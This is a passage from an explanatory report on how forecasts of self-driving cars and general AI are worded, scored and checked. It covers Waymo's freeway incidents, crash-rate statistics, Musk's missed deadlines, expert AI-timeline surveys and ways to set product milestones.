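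When the problems became public, Waymo replied that its cars safely drove through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to SFist (2026). If the incidents all happened within two months, that would be about one failure in 46,000 attempts. But the rate should be based on the number of closed freeway work zones that the cars approached, which Waymo did not give. If they approached 1,000, the failure rate was more than one in 100.

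Waymo updated its software and resumed freeway rides on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, as Holt reports in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed work zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. The California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard", and Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in other states. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026) that Waymo's safety record did not prevent the ban.

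Waymo says that the work-zone incidents in November caused no injuries or collisions, so a freeway crash rate would not have included them either. The measures that California adopted in April might also have missed them, because a car that drives smoothly through a work zone does not brake hard, get stuck or hit anything. The simple forecast that a software update had fixed a known problem failed after just over three months.

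### What Tesla's driverless miles can show

Tesla's driverless cars have covered roughly 2 million miles. The 3/n rule shows how much that distance could establish even with a perfect record:

| Outcome | Upper bound after 2 million clean miles | Human rate | Clean miles needed to match human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.5 per million | 3.77 per million | 0.8 million |
| Serious injury or death | 1.5 per million | 0.21 per million | 14 million |
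| Death | 1.5 per million | 0.0109 per million | 275 million |

The human rates for injuries and serious crashes come from Waymo's comparison, and the rate for deaths is the 2013 national figure. With two or fewer injury crashes, Tesla could claim to injure people less often than human drivers, who would have had seven or eight. But it could not rule out a rate of serious crashes seven times the human one.

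Tesla also could not claim to match Waymo. That would take about 4.5 million miles without an injury crash, because Waymo's injury crash rate is lower than that of human drivers. Any of these claims would also require Tesla to publish its driverless mileage by city and use a human crash rate for the same streets. Its billions of supervised miles cannot substitute for driverless miles, since a human was there to prevent crashes.

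### Forecasting from a crash rate

Crash rates support short-term forecasts that a company or an insurer could plan with, as long as conditions stay about the same. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's cars will cover about 208 million miles in a year. If their injury-crash rate stays at 0.67 per million miles, they will have about 140 such crashes, though chance alone could put the number anywhere from about 115 to 165.

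Crash rates are harder to forecast for a new city. In the five cities where Waymo reports results, its injury-crash rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. A forecaster could reasonably expect the rate in a similar American city without snow to be near that range. The same forecast for Minneapolis would be a guess, because neither the Waymo data nor the human data includes much driving in snow.

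Crash rates are much less useful for predicting when a company will be ready to remove its safety drivers, because the data begin only after it has removed them. Waymo calls its figures "retrospective validation" and uses other methods to decide whether to release software. For a company that still uses safety drivers, a forecaster has to rely on disengagements or simulation, despite their problems. Waymo's record shows that driverless taxis can be much safer than human drivers on city streets, but not when other companies will be ready to operate them.

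Even Waymo drives too few miles to measure progress quickly from crashes. If a new version of its software reduced injury crashes by 20%, Waymo would need about 185 million miles, or 46 weeks at its current pace, to have an 80% chance of confirming the improvement, by Kalra and Paddock's formula. For this reason, the company pools crashes from all its software versions, which gives a precise average but hides the trend a forecaster would want to extrapolate.

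## Forecast dates for self-driving and general AI: how the event was worded

Forecasters have used "self-driving cars" to mean both robotaxi services in some cities and cars people can buy that will take them anywhere while they sleep. Waymo gives more than 500,000 rides a week in about a dozen US cities, according to Rhein-Zeitung (2026), but nobody can buy a car of the second kind. Whether a forecast came true therefore often depends on how someone reads it, and crash rates can't resolve this because they only measure how safe the cars are.

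### Three meanings of "self-driving"

SAE International, an engineering association, sorts automated driving into levels in a standard called J3016. Three of these levels cover most of what people have meant by a self-driving car:

| Meaning | SAE level | Who must be ready to drive | Where it works | Example in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 2 | The person in the driver's seat | Most roads, where regulators allow it | Tesla's FSD (Supervised) |
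| Driverless in some areas | 4 | Nobody in the car | Set zones and conditions | Waymo's taxis |
| Driverless anywhere | 5 | Nobody | Wherever a human could drive | None |

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has tracked his own dated predictions since 2018, describes how the meaning of "self-driving car" has changed in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026). The term used to mean a car, perhaps family-owned, that went wherever its passengers told it to without any human help, even from a remote operator. It now means a taxi service with nobody in the driver's seat.

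Brooks thinks that even Waymo falls short of level 4, because its cars sometimes need help from remote staff. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, but some asked a human to confirm what to do. These requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked intersections. On an ordinary day, a passenger would probably not notice whether the car had asked for help. The same forecast could therefore be correct if judged by what passengers experience but wrong if judged by what the software does alone.

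### Musk's and Tesla's dates

Elon Musk has been giving dates for self-driving Teslas for about a decade. The events he described differ more than the headlines about them suggest:

| Forecast | Event | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla drives from Los Angeles to New York without anyone touching the controls | End of 2017 | Missed |
| Musk, April 2019 | A million Teslas have the hardware and reliability that mean "no one needs to pay attention" | End of 2020 | Missed |
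| Musk, July 2025 | Owners can use unsupervised driving in certain areas | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Ashok Elluswamy, October 2026 | Owners can add their cars to Tesla's robotaxi network, inside its zones | Second quarter of 2027 | Open |
| Musk, December 2026 | Unsupervised driving works "everywhere on Earth" | End of 2027 | Open |

The 2016 event was a single demonstration, which a car could have achieved with an attentive person in the driver's seat. The 2019 event was far more demanding. Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, quotes an article that equates it with level 5. According to ClubAlfa, an Italian car site, Musk had limited the promise to certain areas by July 2025. A year earlier, he had said he would be surprised if unsupervised driving did not arrive.

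In October, Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, gave June 2027 as the date for unsupervised driving in private cars. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* explains that the cars would drive unsupervised only as part of a service that Tesla runs, in places where it already runs one. Tesla's robotaxis serve parts of six metropolitan areas, mostly on slower roads, and still carry a safety driver in the San Francisco Bay Area. Many owners who paid for FSD years ago cannot take part, because Tesla has told them that the HW3 computer in their cars cannot support unsupervised driving. The forecast could therefore come true without changing how most Tesla owners drive.

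Six weeks later, at Tesla's annual meeting, Musk made a much larger claim, saying he was 99% confident that Tesla's unsupervised self-driving would work everywhere. *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that this was Musk's personal forecast, not company guidance. Rhein-Zeitung adds that Musk said he would be "shocked" if the software did not work worldwide in 2027, but that its availability would depend on regulators. He could therefore claim success at the end of 2027 even if most countries still banned driverless Teslas.

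Nobody can check the claim without deciding what "work" means, because the same disengagement rate can support either answer. The volunteer tracker's average for FSD in June was 1,950 miles per critical disengagement. At that rate, a car would complete 99.5% of ten-mile trips without one, which suggests that the software works. But an owner who drives 12,000 miles a year would have about six a year, enough to suggest that the car needs a driver.

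Musk's record gives little reason to accept the 99%. Laplace's rule of succession estimates a probability from a short record by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the results so far. After three misses, it gives the next forecast a 1 in 5 chance of being right. FSD has improved greatly since 2016, which is a reason for a higher estimate, but "everywhere on Earth" is also a harder target than any of the three he missed.

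### Other carmakers and Brooks's scorecard

Like Musk, Nissan and Ford expected self-driving cars early. Nissan said in 2013 that it would be ready to sell several self-driving models by 2020. In 2016, Ford instead announced a car without a steering wheel or pedals, for use by 2021 in a ride-service fleet limited to selected areas. Waymo went on to build this kind of service, while Ford closed its own project in 2022.

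Brooks keeps a chart of 20 forecasts that major executives had made as of 2017. By the start of 2026, the dates for 18 of them had passed, some by seven years. By his count, none had come true, even late.

Brooks worded most of his own predictions to say that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. Such a prediction is wrong only if the event comes sooner, so it is much harder to get wrong than an executive's promise of a car "by 2021", which fails if the car is late. In 2018, for example, Brooks predicted that no public freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021. There was still no such lane years later, so the prediction counts as correct, but anyone who had read it as an estimate of when to expect the lane would have been badly misled. Brooks himself says he was a little too optimistic overall.

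One prediction shows how much his score depends on definitions. In 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service that let passengers freely choose where to be picked up and dropped off before 2032. In January 2025, he conceded that Waymo had a service that looked and felt like this in San Francisco, eight years ahead of his date. But he did not simply mark the prediction wrong, because remote staff help the cars and passengers cannot choose their stopping points quite as freely as in an ordinary taxi.

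In his mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks relaxed his definition for another prediction, that 50 of the 100 biggest US cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. He now counts services with remote helpers, but not those with a safety driver in the front. This makes the prediction easier to disprove, but he still expects to be right, because Waymo would have to go from about ten cities to 50 in 2027. Under the same relaxed definition, however, his 2032 prediction would be a clear miss. Comparing Brooks with the executives therefore requires applying one definition to every forecast on both lists.

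### The Carmack and Atwood bet

Two programmers tried to avoid this problem by writing down their definitions. John Carmack, co-creator of the game *Doom*, bet Jeff Atwood, co-founder of the website Stack Overflow, $10,000 for charity that level 5 cars would be "commercially available for passenger use in major cities" by 1 January 2030. Atwood's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* requires the car to do all the driving in all conditions except natural disasters and emergencies. The journey must require "zero human attention or interaction" once the passenger has chosen a destination. "Major cities" means any of the ten most populous in the United States.

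Waymo's current service would not win Carmack the bet, because its cars drive only in set zones. If the two men had bet on driverless taxis in one large city, he would already have won.

Several terms could still cause an argument in 2030. A level 5 car can by definition drive anywhere, so the phrase about major cities must refer to where people can buy or hail one. "Any of" the ten cities could mean that the cars must be available in one of them or in all ten. The rule about human attention comes straight after a sentence about the passenger, so it is unclear whether it also excludes remote helpers. If the cars stop running in a blizzard, Carmack could argue that the blizzard is an emergency, and Atwood could reply that it is normal winter weather.

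These disputes matter less than the ones over Musk's forecasts because the bet rules out the easiest readings. Only a few borderline cases remain uncertain, and the two men could settle most of them now by email.

### Expert panels on robotaxis and benchmark scores

Forecasters can avoid much of the argument about definitions by predicting something that can be counted. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists and other experts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that, at the panel's launch, the median expert expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from about 0.3% in late 2024.

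That increase requires about six doublings in six years. Waymo's weekly rides rose from about 150,000 in late 2024 to more than 500,000 two years later, or 1.7 doublings. If the total number of ride-hailing trips has stayed about the same, the industry is slightly behind the necessary pace, though the forecast could easily still come true. But a share of trips measures how widely people use driverless taxis, which also depends on prices, factories and permits, so a share of only 5% in 2030 might have nothing to do with how well the cars drive.

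Forecasts of benchmark scores have often been too low. The panel's median expert expected that in 2026 AI would solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one of the benchmark's problem sets. Difficulty varies between sets, so the forecast may be judged against a different score, but this set would have to be unusually easy to explain the whole difference.

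The best-known example is a set of forecasts for MATH, a benchmark of problems from school mathematics competitions. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score a year ahead. The record was then about 7%, and their median forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%. By then, a Google model had reached 50.3%, close to what the same forecasters had expected for 2025.

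More recent forecasts concern METR's time horizons. In a survey that opened in April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked about the 80% horizon, which was then 1.5 hours. "Superforecasters" are people with an unusually good record on earlier questions:

| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Year with a 50% chance of reaching 8 hours |
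|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The experts' two answers imply very different rates of progress. They expected the increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, about 1.2 doublings, within eight months, but expected the increase from 3.4 to 8 hours, also about 1.2 doublings, to take between three and four years. Progress might slow that sharply, but nothing in METR's record suggests that it will. More likely, the experts answered the 2026 question by extending the trend and the eight-hour question by asking themselves when AI would be able to do a day's work.

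While the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its results, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. In earlier models, the 80% horizon was between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizon. If that ratio held, the 80% horizon had reached 2.7 to 4 hours by May, about what all three groups had forecast for December. But the gap between the two horizons may be wider in newer models, and METR considers measurements this high unreliable.

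### Is the contrast real?

In these examples, people expected self-driving too early and high benchmark scores too late, but the examples are not a fair sample of forecasts. Musk's missed promises are reported again each time he makes a new one, and the MATH forecast is famous because it was so wrong. A forecast of 75% on a benchmark that ended at 76% would get little attention.

Steinhardt's forecasters also predicted how accurately image classifiers would label small pictures that an attacker had altered to fool them. Their median forecast was 70.4%, and the result was 66.6%. This benchmark has as clear a score as MATH, but progress was slower than expected. It also measures something closer to the reliable vision a car needs in unfavourable conditions. The kind of ability may therefore affect forecasting errors as much as the clarity of the measure does.

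Driving forecasts have also erred in both directions. If Waymo's service counts as driverless, Brooks's forecast for free-choice taxis in San Francisco was eight years too late. The 18 failed forecasts by executives are better treated as one shared mistake than as 18 separate pieces of evidence of optimism, because the executives had seen the same demonstrations and were competing for the same investors. If the forecasts had been independent, each with even odds, all 18 would fail only about once in 262,000 times, and their failure would be overwhelming evidence of optimism.

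The forecasters also had different incentives. Steinhardt's forecasters earned money for accuracy, while an executive can benefit from an early date even if it proves wrong. Ehsan notes that self-driving supports much of Tesla's market value of $1.68 trillion. Some of the difference between the driving and benchmark forecasts therefore arises because the people forecasting driving were selling a product.

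The choice of questions could create a similar bias in benchmark forecasts. METR suspects that people tend to build benchmarks for abilities that are about to improve. If so, many forecasting questions will be about scores that soon rise quickly, and cautious answers will usually be too low.

Still, there is probably a real difference between the events being forecast. A benchmark score counts as soon as one model achieves it once, by any method its developers choose, whereas driverless cars in a city require the software, vehicles, permits and business to all be ready in the same place. If each of those four has an independent 80% chance of being ready by a given date, the chance that all are ready is only 41%. A forecaster who thinks mainly about the software will predict too early a date, even if they are right about the software.

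To measure the difference properly, researchers would need to ask the same forecasters both kinds of question, choose the questions in advance and count every result. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel comes close to this, since its experts have predicted both robotaxi trips and benchmark scores. So far, its results weakly support the contrast. Benchmark scores have been ahead of the experts' forecasts and robotaxi trips are slightly behind, but the robotaxi question will not be settled until the end of 2030.

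### How wording changes expert surveys

Forecasts of general AI depend even more on wording. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about when machines will be able to do everything people do. It asks some researchers when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when every occupation will be fully automatable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers that 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of the tasks event by 2047 and of the occupations event by 2116.

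AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives the new dates:

| Survey | 50% chance: all tasks | 50% chance: all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

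Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, every occupation should be automatable too. The forecast date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but it was half a century later. The researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large. Respondents may think of things like writing code or translating a page when asked about "every task", and of nurses, judges and priests when asked about "every occupation".

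Wording affects the forecast dates more than eight years of AI progress did. Between 2016 and 2024, a period that included the arrival of ChatGPT, the date for all tasks became 19 years earlier, moving from 2061 to 2042. In the latest survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks makes the date 56 years later. However, the trend within each wording is more informative than either date, because AI Impacts kept its questions nearly identical from one survey to the next, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Both dates have become earlier, so researchers do seem to have become more impressed with AI, however they interpret the questions.

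AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that people have cited the 2023 result for tasks far more widely than the one for occupations. It pools answers to both questions and gets a median of 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Pooling stops writers from choosing the more exciting date, but it combines answers to two questions that respondents apparently understood differently, and nobody in the survey was asked about the event that the 2073 date describes.

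The latest survey has other limits. Only about 10% of the researchers invited took part, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to build its invitation list. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published.

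Experts can disagree widely even when a question is clearly worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites a 2025 survey about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave a probability of 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less. Mathematicians have an established way to decide whether such a problem has been solved, so most of that disagreement must be about how fast AI will improve. When a question is about "all tasks", nobody can tell how much of the disagreement is about AI and how much is about what the question means.

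### Three ways to settle a vague question

#### Checklists

The most direct method is to replace a vague event with a list of things anyone can check. Carmack and Atwood did this for self-driving. The forecasting website Metaculus did it for "weakly general" AI, which it counts as achieved when a single system passes four tests, including the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and an old video game.

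Whoever writes a checklist has to choose its items years in advance and may choose the wrong ones. AI could pass every test on the Metaculus list and still be unable to do most jobs, or it could do most jobs while the list goes unmet because nobody bothers to run one of the tests. One of the four items refers to the standard of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest last held in 2019. A list for self-driving written in 2017 would probably have mentioned snow and steering wheels, but not whether a car stays out of a closed freeway work zone, the problem that led Waymo to suspend its freeway rides in May 2026.

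#### A panel's later judgement

Another approach is to define the term loosely and later ask a panel of experts whether the event has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute does this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

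The experts gave an 80% chance that the event happens at all and, if it does, a 50% chance that it happens by 2050. Together these give only about a 40% chance by 2050, so the experts' date for an even chance is some years later, although headlines would naturally use 2050.

The institute asked its panel what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average expert answered 23%. The first version of the institute's report misleadingly presented this as the probability of the scenario. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the forum post that announced the panel, the institute corrected the wording after a critic pointed out the error.

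The two claims can be very different. Suppose everyone is certain that progress will be moderate, but also expects 23% of panelists to call it rapid. The expected share is then 23%, while the probability that most of the panel will choose the rapid scenario is close to zero. Now suppose there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that every panelist calls it rapid, and that otherwise none will. The expected share is still 23%, but the probability that most of the panel will choose the rapid scenario is now 23% as well. Both cases give the same answer to the panel's question.

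A panel also judges by the standards of its own time. If experts had agreed in 2018 to judge in 2026 whether self-driving cars had arrived, many would now say yes because of Waymo, although in 2018 they were thinking of a car that a family could own and send anywhere. The same could happen with AGI. People might get used to capable systems and expect more before calling one AGI, or companies might use the term so freely that people come to expect less. A forecaster then has to predict how people will use the term as well as how AI will change.

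#### Reciprocal scoring

Some questions will not be settled for decades, or ever, so nobody can reward forecasters for accuracy in time to motivate them. Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock proposed reciprocal scoring for such questions in 2021. They divide skilled forecasters into groups that cannot communicate, and score each person by how close their answer is to another group's median answer. Forecasters who expect the others to work hard and report honestly can best predict that median by trying to work out the truth. In an experiment on questions that did have answers, forecasters scored this way were about as accurate as those scored on the outcomes.

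Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to think carefully before they answer, but it does not determine whether the event happened, so it cannot settle a bet or trigger a company's plan. It also discourages people from using knowledge that others lack. Suppose an engineer has seen unpublished test results and puts the chance of driverless cars in Chicago by 2029 at 60%, but expects the other group to say 30%. She would expect to score best by answering 30%, which leaves out what she learned from the test results.

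Shared mistakes are a more serious problem for self-driving and AGI. If Karger and his co-authors had tested executives in 2017, each would have correctly predicted that the others expected driverless cars by about 2021, and all would have scored well. Their agreement would have looked like evidence for that date, and only the outcome, several years later, could have revealed the mistake.

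## Setting product milestones without a single score

A product team has to define "self-driving" in advance, because it must decide when to order cars, hire staff and take the driver out, usually before any single number can show that the cars are ready. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of how several companies test automated driving, found that testers struggled to define "safe enough" and reported no solution that generally works. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the industry has no agreed way to judge readiness. A team can still plan if it writes down exactly what it will claim about its cars and what evidence would support that claim.

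### Writing the milestone as a claim

The team could replace a promise of "full autonomy by 2028" with the claim that a certain car model, running a certain software version, can carry passengers in four named districts, on streets with speed limits up to 35 mph, in dry weather or light rain, and cause fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the same streets. This covers most of what Lin and colleagues want in an evaluation contract. If the evidence for rain is weak, the team can drop rain and keep the rest of the claim.

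The claim also needs a separate target for each level of harm. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives an invented example of a system that drives only in traffic jams. Human drivers there cause 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths per billion hours, a total of 900 casualties. A system that caused 700 casualties over the same number of hours, including 30 deaths, would cause fewer casualties than human drivers but kill three times as many people.

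Under UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles, a company must present a safety case, a structured argument of the kind California now requires. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who led the technical work on the standard, told Mobility Engineering Tech that "we're standardizing the safety case", rather than the product. The argument must cover, for example, what happens if mud covers a sensor, according to UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes UL 4600. A whole fleet raises thousands of such questions, and the company has to present its evidence and state the remaining risk for each one.

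But UL 4600 does not set a required level of safety. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that whoever writes the safety case also defines what "safe" means in it. Two companies could both follow the standard and aim for very different crash rates. A bill before the US Congress would set a minimum for self-driving trucks by requiring a safety case that shows they are at least as safe as ordinary trucks.

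### Waymo's twelve criteria

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe how Waymo decides whether to release a new version of its system. The company uses twelve criteria, and these six bear most directly on how the cars behave:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Staged conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference such as a model of an attentive, unimpaired human |
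| Predicted collision risk | Real crashes and simulated outcomes of close calls, compared with human rates at each severity |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and cars that staff have to retrieve |
| Rules of the road | Success rates in scenarios that test traffic law |
| High-severity assessment | Performance in scenarios likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
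| Field safety | Problems after release, with the power to suspend the service |

The others cover hazard analysis, cybersecurity, checks of technical requirements, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, the worst plausible result of each software bug, and the tracking of unresolved risks.

Waymo sets targets before each review, and the specialist responsible for each criterion reports on it to a committee of senior leaders. The committee makes a recommendation to a safety board, which decides. No formula combines the twelve results, and no criterion automatically outranks the others, though single events have blocked releases.

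The board also decides how to release the software. It can exclude driving in dense fog, limit the total miles, divide those miles between cities, or begin with part of the fleet. This helps planning because a team with incomplete evidence can ask for a small release instead of a delay.

Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets, so outsiders cannot judge how strict the process is. Waymo says it applies the criteria before it expands its service, so its cars presumably passed such a review before they began carrying passengers on freeways. The cars later drove into closed work zones, and outsiders cannot tell whether the criteria missed this risk or Waymo accepted too much of it.

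### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, explained in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why good demonstrations take so long to become products. A demo that works 90% of the time has its first nine. Reaching 99% adds a second nine and 99.9% a third, and Karpathy thinks each nine takes the same amount of work. Around 2014, he took a ride in an early Waymo car that he remembers as perfect, and he thought the product was close. Waymo took about another decade to build up its taxi service.

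One perfect ride is weak evidence, since a car that fails on one ride in ten will give a perfect ride 90% of the time. By the 3/n rule, even 20 perfect rides show only that the car fails on less than about one ride in seven. The company may also have chosen an easy route.

Each nine of reliability cuts failures tenfold, which takes 3.3 doublings of the distance between failures. If the team does the same amount of work every year, Karpathy's rule implies exponential progress. He recalled "maybe three nines or two nines" in his five years at Tesla, which implies a doubling time of six to nine months. METR estimated a doubling time of 20 months for Tesla's software, and at that rate a single nine takes five and a half years. Karpathy was unsure how many nines there were and did not define a failure, so the two doubling times may describe different things.

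Patel objected that today's AI models already have the perception and common sense that self-driving teams had to build, so deploying AI in a new job might be more like taking a working driverless car to a new city. Karpathy agreed only in part, because the models still make many mistakes. He also thinks that serious software needs many nines of reliability, just as driving does, since one error can leak the personal data of millions of people.

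### Shortening a 200-month plan

Suppose a team's cars have a dangerous failure on one ride in 10,000, and the team wants one in 10 million. That is a thousandfold improvement, or ten doublings, and the extrapolation formula gives about 200 months at a 20-month doubling time. Few companies could finance a plan that lasts more than 16 years, so the team looks for ways to shorten it:

| Change to the plan | Starting rate | Target | Doublings | Months |
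|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 10.0 | 199 |
| Easier streets with an eighth of the failures | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 10 million | 7.0 | 139 |
| Remote help that prevents 90% of failures | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 6.6 | 133 |
| Target ten times less strict | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 6.6 | 133 |
| All three | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.3 | 6 |

Limiting a self-driving service to easier streets reduces the number of customers it can serve. If 60% of the places people want to visit are inside the service area, and people choose their starting points and destinations independently, only 36% of trips will have both ends inside it. The car must also detect when it is leaving the conditions it can handle, for example when a shower turns into a flood.

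Remote assistants have to be paid, and relying on them creates new ways to fail. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman considers remote help essential for today's robotaxis but sets four conditions. The car has to know when to ask, which is hard because machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The assistant has to understand the scene, and also needs enough time and control to resolve the problem. The company has to limit the assistants' mistakes, because the car may be unable to catch them.

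The number of assistants a company needs depends on peak demand. If 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour and each request takes a minute, about 17 assistants will be busy on average. If a power cut makes every car ask within the same ten minutes, the company will need 100.

A less strict target is less safe. At 500,000 rides a week, roughly Waymo's current volume, one failure in 10 million rides means a failure every 20 weeks, while one in a million means a failure every two weeks. The company has to decide whether its passengers and regulators would accept the higher rate, and it should do so before it knows which target its cars can reach.

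The six-month figure assumes that the reductions in failures from easier streets and remote help multiply. But the easier streets may exclude the work zones where remote staff help most. If remote help then prevented only half of the remaining failures, the wait would be 53 months. The team should measure how much the two reductions overlap before it promises a date.

### Near misses and weighted interventions

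Proving that a car fails less than once in a million rides takes about 3 million rides without a failure. A pilot service with 1,000 rides a week would need 58 years to complete them. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) therefore distinguish lagging measures, such as crashes, which confirm how safe a system was, from leading measures, which predict how safe it will be. They want companies to keep collecting both after release and to respond to near misses before anyone gets hurt.

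Measuring the rate of near misses takes much less driving than measuring the rate of crashes, but a crash forecast based on near misses depends on the ratio between the two staying the same. New software might follow other cars more closely but brake more reliably, which would produce more near misses and fewer crashes, so a team should recheck the ratio after each major release.

Counts of safety drivers' interventions are more useful if the team weights them. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes measures that weight each type of incident by its severity. Here is an invented comparison of two software versions over the same distance:

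| Type of intervention | Weight | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 100 | 60 |
| Moderate | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Severe | 100 | 1 | 3 |
| Total number | – | 111 | 71 |
| Weighted total | – | 300 | 440 |

Drivers intervened 36% less often with the new version, but the weighted total rose by 47%. All of that rise comes from two extra severe events, which could easily be chance. The weights are also a matter of judgement, so the team should fix them in advance and report the severe events separately.

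### Failures of a new kind

A falling failure rate does not show how many kinds of failure the team has yet to discover. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives an approximate answer from the failure log:

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all failures logged

If the log contains 200 failures and 60 kinds appear in it only once, the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is 60/200, or 30%. This works because each of those 60 failures would have been new to a team that had seen only the other 199.

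This also limits what the team can gain by fixing known problems. If engineers fixed every kind of failure in the log and created no new ones, about 30% of the original failure rate would remain, an improvement of only 1.7 doublings.

Koopman (2018) argues in *Software Risk and Autonomy* that the remaining share could be far higher in driving, and compares two imaginary worlds in which a car meets a dangerous surprise every million miles. In the first there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. In the second there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. After a billion miles of testing, engineers in the first world have seen every kind about ten times and can fix them all. Engineers in the second have seen 1% of the kinds, and fixing those raises the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million. Statisticians call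 the second pattern a heavy tail, because rare events together make up much of the total.

The Good–Turing estimate can tell the two worlds apart, but only after a lot of driving:

| Miles tested | Surprises logged | Expected estimate with 100 kinds | Expected estimate with 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 | 90% | Almost 100% |
| 100 million | 100 | 37% | Almost 100% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | Under 0.01% | 99% |

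The estimate depends on how engineers sort failures. If they file "missed a pedestrian in a yellow coat" separately from "missed a pedestrian in a red coat", more kinds of failure will appear only once and the estimate will rise. It also applies only while the cars keep driving in similar conditions, so it can't be used for a new city. A team should define its categories before it starts counting, and calculate a separate estimate for dangerous failures.

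Koopman's example assumes that each fix handles one kind of surprise. A general improvement, such as slowing down whenever the scene looks unfamiliar, could handle thousands of kinds that nobody has listed. Waymo's injury record on city streets suggests that a company can get far below the human crash rate despite rare surprises, at least with remote help. But Koopman warns that retraining sometimes fails to fix even a known problem, and cites a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses.

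### Putting a range on the date

A team that has chosen its measure and target still needs to know how far to trust the trend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested simple forecasts on the cost histories of 53 technologies. They repeatedly picked a past date, made a forecast using only earlier data, and compared it with what happened. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless.

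They treat progress as a random walk with drift, which means that a technology improves at some average rate but each year's good or bad luck carries over into all later years. In the simplest version of their model, the typical error of a forecast is:

typical error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of the random variation in a year's change, τ is the number of years ahead being forecast, and m is the number of past yearly changes the forecast is based on. Under the root, the τ term comes from future random variation, and the τ²/m term comes from error in estimating the average rate from only m changes. The second term is larger when τ is greater than m.

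Suppose a team has five yearly changes, which average 0.6 doublings (a 20-month doubling time) and typically vary by 0.3:

| Years ahead | Expected doublings | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 to 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 1.1 to 4.9 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 2.8 to 9.2 |
| 16.7 | 10.0 | 5 to 15 |

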